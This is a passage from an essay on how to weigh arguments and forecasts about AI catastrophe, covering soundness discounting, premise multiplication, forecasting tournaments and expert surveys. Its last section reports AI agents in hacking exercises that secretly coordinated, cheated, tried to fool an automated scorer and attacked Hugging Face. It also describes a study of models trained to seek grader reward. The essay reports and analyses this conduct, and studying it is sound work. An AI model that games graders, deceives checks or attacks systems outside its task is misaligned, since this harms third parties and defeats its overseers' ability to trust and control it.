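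But a rational person's confidence about the fuel should match her opinion of what the readings support. So if it was rational for Aisha to be evenly split about what they support, it was also rational, on seeing them, to be evenly split about the fuel. The readings alone then didn't support "enough fuel", although the story began by assuming that they did. If they support it only in combination with her judgement that they do, a pilot who understood this would know that the readings alone favour neither answer. She couldn't sincerely judge that they favour one, so her instrument would have nothing to measure. Schoenfield concludes that rationality can't be both what the instrument measures and the standard for using the instrument.

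She sketches a suggestion of her own, that Aisha isn't really in doubt about rationality. If asked before take-off what certain readings would mean, Aisha would have had no idea on the spot, though she would have worked it out correctly if she had sat down to think. She relies on her careful thinking as she would on an expert. When she learns that a lack of oxygen may be impairing that thinking, she goes back to having no idea what the readings mean.

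This describes most readers of the catastrophe argument quite well, since they had no worked-out opinion before reading it. But for Aisha, having no idea meant even odds, and hardly anyone thinks a person who knows nothing about AI should put the chance of human extinction at 50%.

### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Schoenfield's instrument answers yes or no, but many arguments about risk end in a probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what people should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They answered that the report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is right. Readers also have to allow for the possibility that it is wrong:

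P(C) = P(C | sound) × P(sound) + P(C | unsound) × P(unsound)

Here C is the catastrophe, and "sound" means that the reasoning is good enough for its estimate to hold. Suppose the report has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues were writing about fears that a particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, might threaten humanity. The point also applies to the physicists who calculated in 1945 that an atomic bomb wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere, because the margin of safety they found was only as trustworthy as their calculation.

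The same formula applies to alarming arguments. Suppose a reader would consider catastrophe 90% likely if the argument for it were sound. The table shows the probability they should give catastrophe, depending on how likely they think the argument is to be sound and on their fallback, the probability they would give catastrophe if the argument were unsound.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Credence with a fallback of 3% | Credence with a fallback of 10% |
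|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 82% |
| 40% | 38% | 42% |
| 10% | 12% | 18% |
| 1% | 4% | 11% |

The less people trust the argument, the more their confidence should depend on the fallback, meaning the probability they would assign to catastrophe without the argument. Yet few people who distrust the argument have thought about what that probability should be.

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that an argument is sound by asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly and whether the calculations are correct. All three can go wrong in particle physics. They also cite hospital studies that found errors in 1% to 2% of drug doses, even though lives were at stake. The arithmetic in the catastrophe argument is simple, so most of the doubt is about whether capable agents tend to seek power, as the theory claims, and whether that theory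 describes the systems companies will build. A reader who gives the theory 70%, its application to AI 60% and the arithmetic 98% gets about a 41% chance that the argument is sound.

Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates just as it raises very low ones. A reader might think that the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes extinction certain if it is sound, and put the chance of extinction at 3% if it is flawed. That reader can be 99% confident of extinction only if the chance of a flaw is about 1% or less. One analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument about machines that don't yet exist is unlikely to be more reliable than a biomedical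 paper.

A second, independent argument should raise the reader's confidence. If each argument has a 40% chance of being sound, the chance that both are unsound is 36%, compared with 60% for one alone. If catastrophe is 90% likely when at least one argument is sound, the second argument raises the reader's credence from 38% to about 59%. A second argument that shares a premise with the first adds less, because both fail if that premise is false.

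*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) shows how much the method of discounting can matter ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Its author had worked through eleven claims and arrived at 37.5%, then thought this far too high and scaled it down with a series of correction factors, one of them for the failure of past doomsday predictions. The result was 3.38%. A year later the author called that a mistake. The new method gives 40% weight to an updated estimate of 42.22% and 60% weight to 0.88%, the median figure from a group of forecasters with excellent records:

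0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% ≈ 17.42%

This has the same form as the soundness formula, with the forecasters supplying the fallback. Scaling down has no such fallback, so each new reason for doubt cuts the estimate again, and a reader with enough reasons can bring any figure close to zero, even if the reasons overlap. But the new method's result also depends on choices that could have been made differently. The author admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary, and taking the geometric mean of the odds with the same weights would have given about 5%.

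### The dispute over the fallback

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that dramatic claims about the future should start out with very low probabilities. In a December 2025 post, he criticised what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit, in which the defender of a challenged claim replies, without new evidence, that it surely deserves at least a 1% chance and that 1% is enough to make it enormously important. His main example is the claim that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk of extinction will be tiny for perhaps a million years or more. He makes the same complaint about the claim that AI poses a significant near-term risk to humanity's future and that people can readily reduce this risk. He thinks supporters of such claims have offered too little evidence to overcome their initial implausibility.

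Thorstad uses the "time of carols" to show how low a starting probability can be. In this imagined future, everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. Nobody gives it a 1% chance, and Thorstad says a probability as low as one in 10^100 would hardly surprise him. People can invent any number of such futures, and because most of them are incompatible with each other, most must be very improbable.

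Richard Chappell, a philosopher whom Thorstad had quoted as an example, replied in the comments on the post. He said he had been explaining how small probabilities combine with large stakes, not trying to prove that the right figure was 1%. He also argued that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that critics are "stacking the deck" if they treat their own priors as the default and demand extensive argument from everyone else. Chappell finds some of Thorstad's assumptions about the limits of future technology very hard to believe.

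Another commenter thought the carols were a poor comparison because the scenario is so specific, nobody argues for it, and people want to survive and will try to make the world safer. The last reason supports the claim that a dangerous period will end, but it counts against AI catastrophe, since almost nobody wants a catastrophe and many people will try to prevent one.

Chappell is right that neither side can claim the default without arguing for it. But even if everyone accepted a very low fallback, a sceptic would also have to be nearly sure that the argument is unsound to dismiss the danger. With a fallback of zero, a 10% chance that the argument is sound still gives a credence of 9%.

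Thorstad's position is stronger than it may look, because the chance that an argument is sound also depends on the prior. Suppose a reader gives catastrophe a 1% chance before examining the argument. If a sound argument would make catastrophe 90% likely, the reader can't think the argument has more than about a 1.1% chance of being sound, or their credence in catastrophe would already be above 1%. To raise that chance of soundness to 40%, studying the argument has to provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 60. Few people judge arguments well enough for feeling convinced to be evidence that strong, since arguments for false claims often convince people. The reader would need to check the premises against evidence about AI.

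A fallback probability of exactly zero is hard to defend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the total risk into the part that passes through one specified disaster and the part that doesn't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. Leaving out the second part means assuming that its probability is zero. Similarly, someone who finds a flaw in the argument about AI systems seizing power learns little about the other ways AI could go badly wrong.

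### Multiplying the premises

A reader can estimate the probability of each premise and multiply the results, rather than judge the whole argument at once. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for catastrophe by 2070, giving each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at some important tasks | 65% |
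| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

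The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to above 10%. He had always called it unstable, and said his central figure moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Using the lowest and highest values he found reasonable gave a range of 1% to 40%. Even modest changes compound over six steps. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points takes the product from 5% to 12%, and lowering each by ten points takes it to about 2%.

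In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns against this whole method. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

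Yudkowsky thinks Silver went wrong by judging Trump's chances at the later stages as they looked in 2015. If Trump had already cleared four stages, he was obviously a stronger candidate than Silver had believed, but people find it hard to revise their views that much over victories they are only imagining. Other forecasters forget that there may be more than one route to the outcome, so some of their stages aren't necessary. People also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. If nobody will go above 80% for any stage, the combined probability of six stages can't exceed 26%, and a sceptic can lower it further by adding a seventh.

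Yudkowsky had called the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them later) an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman objected that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had ignored other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of how the method had performed before anyone called it a fallacy. He has a point, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, some outcomes do need many things to happen, and one surprising nomination doesn't show that people usually get the probabilities wrong.

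Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's objection and tried to guard against it. He rewrote the argument with only three premises, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also called 5% a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises was false, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for that.

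Carlsmith's first two premises show how conditioning works. AI agents have improved so quickly since 2021 that many readers would now put both close to 100%. If his other figures stay the same, the product rises to about 10%. On Yudkowsky's account, those figures should be reconsidered too, because someone who underestimated how soon such systems would arrive may also have misjudged the later steps. But reconsidering them could lower them as easily as raise them. For instance, experience with AI agents might show that companies are better at controlling these systems than Carlsmith expected.

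Carlsmith tried to allow for two sources of error in his 5% estimate. He writes that most of the people he discusses AI with worry about it, which probably distorts his judgement, and that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong. Discounting his estimate again for the same reasons would count them twice. The soundness formula would lower it only to about 4% anyway, given a 40% chance that the argument is sound and a fallback of 3%.

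The opposite mistake is to add up too many routes to disaster. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who slightly overestimates each of a long list of possibilities can make almost anything look likely. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in ten ways, each with a 10% chance. Adding the chances gives 100%, but if the ten are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 65%, and if they are ten descriptions of the same scenario, it is 10%.

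The result also depends on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests that Carlsmith may have biased his estimate by framing the task as avoiding a catastrophe, instead of asking how likely people are to reach a state they would be happy with. Multiplying probabilities weakens a five-step argument for doom, but it can also make safety look unlikely if safety requires five things that are each 80% likely. If forecasters estimate the risk both ways and get very different answers, at least one of their lists of steps is misleading.

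### What the numbers are for

In October 2026 Harford asked what anyone hopes to achieve by exchanging such figures. He thinks many predictions are small talk, which he calls "cognitive snack food", and others are ways to attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, believed he could predict the economy with ideas borrowed from Isaac Newton. His method didn't work especially well, but he advertised his more successful forecasts to good effect.

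Even an accurate number may be of little use. Harford describes a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate, but the planners hadn't asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government told that the chance of catastrophe is 10% wouldn't know which precautions to take, because those depend on whether the danger comes from one system escaping control or from many systems slowly taking over human jobs and decisions. Carlsmith's six figures are more useful than their product for this reason. Someone who doubts the third premise should look at alignment research, while someone who doubts the fifth should look at how well institutions respond to accidents.

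Ajeya Cotra, who is very worried about AI, has some sympathy with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are good evidence. Strict rules let people with very different priors agree on what has been established, but they are slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and the first report of the UN's climate panel came 94 years later. A government that waits for that standard of proof before taking precautions against AI is still relying on a probability, because it is acting as if the present risk were too low to justify any.

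### When a precaution is worth its cost

People don't need a precise probability to make a decision. They need to know whether it is above or below the point at which a precaution becomes worthwhile. If a measure removes a certain fraction of the risk, it pays when

probability of catastrophe × fraction of the risk removed > cost as a share of what is at stake

Suppose a long worldwide ban on more capable AI would halve the risk of catastrophe, but people would miss out on cures and prosperity worth 5% of everything a catastrophe would destroy. The ban would be worthwhile only if catastrophe were more than 10% likely. A less restrictive measure, such as strict testing, that also halved the risk but sacrificed only 0.5% would be worthwhile if catastrophe were more than 1% likely.

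A reader at 38% should support both the testing and the ban, and a reader at 12% should too, though narrowly. Carlsmith's original 5% and a fallback of 3% would each justify only the testing, so some readers who reject the catastrophe argument completely should still want it. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* moves from 3.38%, which would not justify the ban, to 17.42%, which would, mostly because of a change in how it discounts the same kind of argument. Harford's doubts about the numbers are therefore most serious for expensive measures, where the threshold is in the middle of the disputed range.

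If the cost of acting is fixed, the probability needed to justify it falls as the stakes grow. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is a good reason to believe in God. An unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward. The man thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise, so the mugger offers a reward worth many trillions of times as much as the wallet. If the man decides by multiplying the reward by its probability, he has to hand over the wallet, and if the man hesitates, the mugger can promise more.

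Almost everyone agrees that the reasoning in the mugging case goes wrong somewhere, but they disagree about where. One answer is that the mugger's promise should become less believable at least as fast as the promised reward grows. Chappell says he is inclined to treat such cases this way. Another answer is to ignore probabilities below some limit. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested about one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has defended about one in two quadrillion. A third answer is that a stranger across the road might reward the victim just as richly for keeping his wallet. Critics of Pascal similarly objected that there might be a god who punishes believers.

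The case for precautions against AI isn't a Pascal's mugging if the chance of catastrophe is 3%, or even 1%. Most homeowners insure against fires, which are less likely than that in any given year. The case comes closer to a mugging when people multiply a minute probability by the trillions of descendants humanity might have, which is the reasoning Thorstad mainly objects to. Estimates of the chance that a single project would prevent a catastrophe are small, but not absurdly small. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who defend prioritizing the far future, suggested that $1 billion, spent well, would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe would kill the eight billion people now alive, the spending would save at least 80,000 lives on average, at a cost of at most $12,500 each, without counting any descendants.

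That figure is the conclusion of an argument, and so is the claim that a ban would halve the risk. Someone who discounts the argument for the danger should discount the argument for the remedy by the same standard. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the case for the ban is sound, and that otherwise the ban does nothing. The ban then removes 20% of the risk on average, not 50%, and is worthwhile only if catastrophe is more than 25% likely. If an unsound ban would also raise the risk by a tenth, perhaps by driving research into secret laboratories, the threshold rises to about 36%. The reader at 38% would still narrowly support the ban, but the reader at 12% would now firmly oppose it. Opponents of the ban have to discount their own argument too, since the 5% loss from the ban depends on a forecast of what AI would otherwise have achieved.

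## What the disagreement among experts and forecasters shows

Estimates of the danger from AI can differ by a factor of more than a hundred, even among people who have studied the question for longer than most readers. Readers who don't trust their own estimate of how likely the catastrophe argument is to be sound therefore can't borrow an agreed one from them. In 2022 and 2023, researchers brought some of these people together and gave them weeks or months to change one another's minds.

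### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. Participants made forecasts, wrote their reasons, discussed them in teams and then revised their forecasts.

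The Forecasting Research Institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations. It couldn't pay for accuracy about the year 2100, so on distant questions it rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction. This supports the lower estimates only if people who are good at predicting others' opinions are also good at predicting events. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's answers, and they are a fairly small group who had often discussed forecasts together.

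According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI, where specialists put the chance of extinction at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

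This would be surprising if the participants had all been ideal reasoners. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule must agree once their credences are common knowledge between them. The participants may have started with very different priors, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests instead that people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when the outcome is too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. In support, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding is ambiguous, because someone who thinks AI becomes deadly only once it surpasses humans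 would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for later.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on FRI's announcement, they described arguing in writing with a dozen mostly anonymous users and waiting more than a week for replies. One had forgotten the question by the time a reply came. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. The 3% figure may therefore partly reflect which specialists signed up.

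The 0.38% figure may also depend on how the question was worded. When FRI surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different examples. An FRI employee thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the specialists had already thought about the topic and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

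### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran another project, this time only about AI, with 22 people. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

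They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy. The definition excludes a future in which billions of people survive but permanently lose control to machines, although the catastrophe argument includes that outcome too. One commenter thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction.

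Over eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The two changes are similar in terms of odds, although the second is much larger in percentage points. The sceptics' odds rose by a factor of about 1.2, while the concerned group's fell from 1:3 to 1:4, a factor of 0.75. Even these small changes often had little to do with argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

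Laziness and misunderstanding don't explain the result well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. By contrast, chatbots shifted the views of members of the British public on political questions by nine points in nine minutes. But FRI's participants were probably harder to persuade than most informed readers, because FRI had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and many of them had already thought hard about the future.

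The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and was then called ARC Evals, would find that AI could operate autonomously, including by resisting attempts to shut it down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

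FRI gives an example of a question that a sceptic who starts at 1% might find relatively informative. There is a one in five chance that the answer will be yes, which would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 3.4%, still far below the concerned group's. Otherwise it would fall to about 0.4%. Both groups also thought it would be highly informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030.

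Four questions did much to divide them:

- how long it will take for AI to far surpass humans in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

A more general disagreement lay behind these. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals. They also disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The concerned group was more willing to rely on them, but the sceptics thought they were of little use for predicting the future.

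The groups' estimates were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and included more kinds of harm. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. Since FRI changed both the period and the outcomes, these figures don't show how much the longer period alone narrowed the gap. Many sceptics found even their low estimates for this century worrying, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

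### Ignorance, concern and causes

Perhaps many AI experts are unworried because they have never studied the catastrophe argument. To examine this possibility, Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and about 10% replied. Of these, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence (the idea that power helps with almost any goal) or had only heard the term. A third said the same of the alignment problem.

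Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity with the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. A more striking difference was that 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

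Field suggests that some experts are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments, but people may also learn the terms because they are already worried. AI safety researchers, who use these terms at work, were only 9% of the respondents but were much more worried than the rest, so they could account for some of the correlation between knowing the terms and being worried.

Field also ran an experiment in which respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the passages had any effect. This counts a little against ignorance as the main explanation, though a five-minute passage can't teach someone a whole field and only 87 people got that far in the survey. FRI's sceptics are better evidence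 against it, because they knew the arguments well enough to summarise them and still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

Those sceptics also seemed to care no less than the others about human survival. Koçak and colleagues found much the same pattern in public debate when they analysed podcast interviews. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers, and 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. They then traced each contradiction to the premises behind it. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and 11% were about values. Only 19% were about present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises.

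The optimists most often argued that no credible path leads to superintelligence in the near term, while the pessimists most often argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have no place for humans. Across all the AI risks in the interviews, pessimistic conclusions rested on only slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.9 compared with 5.5, although Pinker complains that people who fear AI pile assumption on assumption.

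If the disagreement is mostly about causes and forecasts, evidence could reduce it. Researchers can investigate some of the causes now, and some of the forecasts can already be checked against what happened.

### Who has been more accurate

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' probabilities with the outcomes. The MATH benchmark tests AI models on competition math problems, MMLU on exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY on understanding long passages.

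| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for the two groups' views about the pace of progress. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But a single error, such as expecting progress in language models to slow down, could have made all four forecasts worse, so the true figure is much lower.

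Specialists were no more accurate overall. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, for example, and the average forecaster in either group did not beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. FRI also found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk.

Other records also show that people underestimated AI. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a large survey expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months.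 Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Some of the people most worried about AI expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. They later raised this figure to about 75%. That is still a good result for such an aggressive scenario, but anyone who always predicts rapid progress will do well in years when progress is rapid, whether or not they understand what drives it.

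### From speed to catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe depends on when very capable AI will arrive and on what will happen when it does. The forecasts that can be checked so far test only the timing. FRI's survey after the tournament shows how much the timing matters. The superforecasters who replied had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but they raised it to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who now expects such AI by 2070 should therefore think extinction more than four times as likely as in 2022, but the specialists' estimate on the same assumption would still be six times as high.

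The superforecasters' mistakes about AI may also be relevant to the second part. FRI's sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, doubted extinction partly because they assumed that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption has worked badly for AI so far, which is a reason to rely on it less when estimating extinction risk. But the concerned group's comparison with extinct mammals has not passed any test yet.

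In November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates for very powerful AI much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds that such AI would exist before 2029. Also in November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

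The AI Futures Project's main new evidence was a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's own model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. Such an improbable result is a good reason to revise the model and to be less sure of the forecasts that replace it.

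METR's figures are uncertain too. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), notes that under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed. METR also concluded that changes in the growth of computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people who reconsidered their forecasts because of the same study. They include Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. If ten forecasters change their forecasts because of one study, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the study's own. The study also measured only how fast AI is improving. Lifland and colleagues add that companies are not on track to align a superhuman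 researcher. That may be true, but METR's measurement of speed isn't evidence for it, though the measurement does mean that companies would have less time to solve the problem.

### Direction, speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams takes the forecasting record seriously but remains a sceptic. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he describes the view that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Each of these three predictions combines a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about speed and scale.

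Williams mostly doubts the speed and scale of the predicted change. "Crazy things rarely happen", he writes, and this would be the largest and fastest change in human history. He calls his scepticism responsible because it accepts what AI can already do and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce. But he knows of no decisive argument against the view, so sceptics have to allow that it may be true. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in what societies decide to do. He also thinks even the best sceptical arguments show only that AI will improve more slowly and unevenly than believers expect, and that the world will have longer to adapt.

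Anyone who accepts the three claims concedes a lot about what AI will be able to do, but none of the claims is about whether AI will harm anyone. A sceptic could accept all three, including the one about speed, and still expect people to keep control. Someone who accepts only the claim about direction could still expect a catastrophe that takes a century.

Speed still matters to the danger, because slower progress gives people more chances to notice and correct mistakes. LeCun relies on this when he argues that superintelligence will emerge gradually and that safety measures can keep up, so evidence of faster progress should worry him. Yampolskiy replies that a mistake that kills everyone allows no second attempt, however gradual the progress. If he is right, slower progress mainly postpones the disaster, and a reader who agrees with the sceptics only about speed should expect it later but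 not think it much less likely.

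## Whether observed AI behaviour can replace argument

Nobody can test Yampolskiy's claim that humanity would get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence. But researchers can now observe capable AI agents at work, which they couldn't do when Bostrom wrote his book. Having once believed Velikovsky gives a reader reason to doubt their own sense that an argument is sound, but little reason to doubt a report that hundreds of AI agents attacked a company. The more the case for catastrophe depends on such reports, the less it depends on the reader's ability to judge arguments. Readers still need an argument, though, to get from what today's agents did to what far more capable systems would do.

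### Agents that wanted to pass

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a series of hacking exercises and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations.

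The agents were mostly trying to pass the exercises. The exercises' creators estimate that 30% to 40% of them are impossible to solve in the permitted way. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but they assumed that an automated scorer would check their methods, a check OpenAI had never switched on. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

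This is evidence for the first premise of the catastrophe argument, that some advanced systems will be goal-directed. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others. Their teamwork was patchy (one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan), but the attack looked more like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal than like the accidents Hägele and colleagues expected. The agents also acquired passwords and access because these would help them pass, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale.

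But passing an exercise is a narrow goal, and an agent with that goal may want nothing more once the exercise ends. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The agents knew that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, so the incident shows that agents will break rules they understand, but not how far they would go. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour.

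The investigators also had to rely on AI to read most of the evidence, because there were about 1,300 transcripts and most were extremely long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. They caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

Suppose an incident like this was 90% likely if the catastrophe argument is right and 45% likely if it is wrong, since faulty software might also cheat on an impossible test. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a reader who initially gave the argument a 10% chance of being right should raise that to about 18%.

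### Models that please their grader

The second premise is that the systems' goals will probably be disastrous for humans. Part of the case for it is that training can give a system a goal its developers didn't intend, and researchers have begun to measure this. If an automated grader scores a model's answers during training, the model might learn to seek high scores from the grader instead of doing what its developers want. Both aims usually lead to the same answers, so developers can't distinguish them with ordinary tests.

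*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two aims by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used an AI model to write thousands of fictional documents. They trained one copy of OpenAI's o3 on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to be honest. They did this with versions of o3 from two stages of the same training run.

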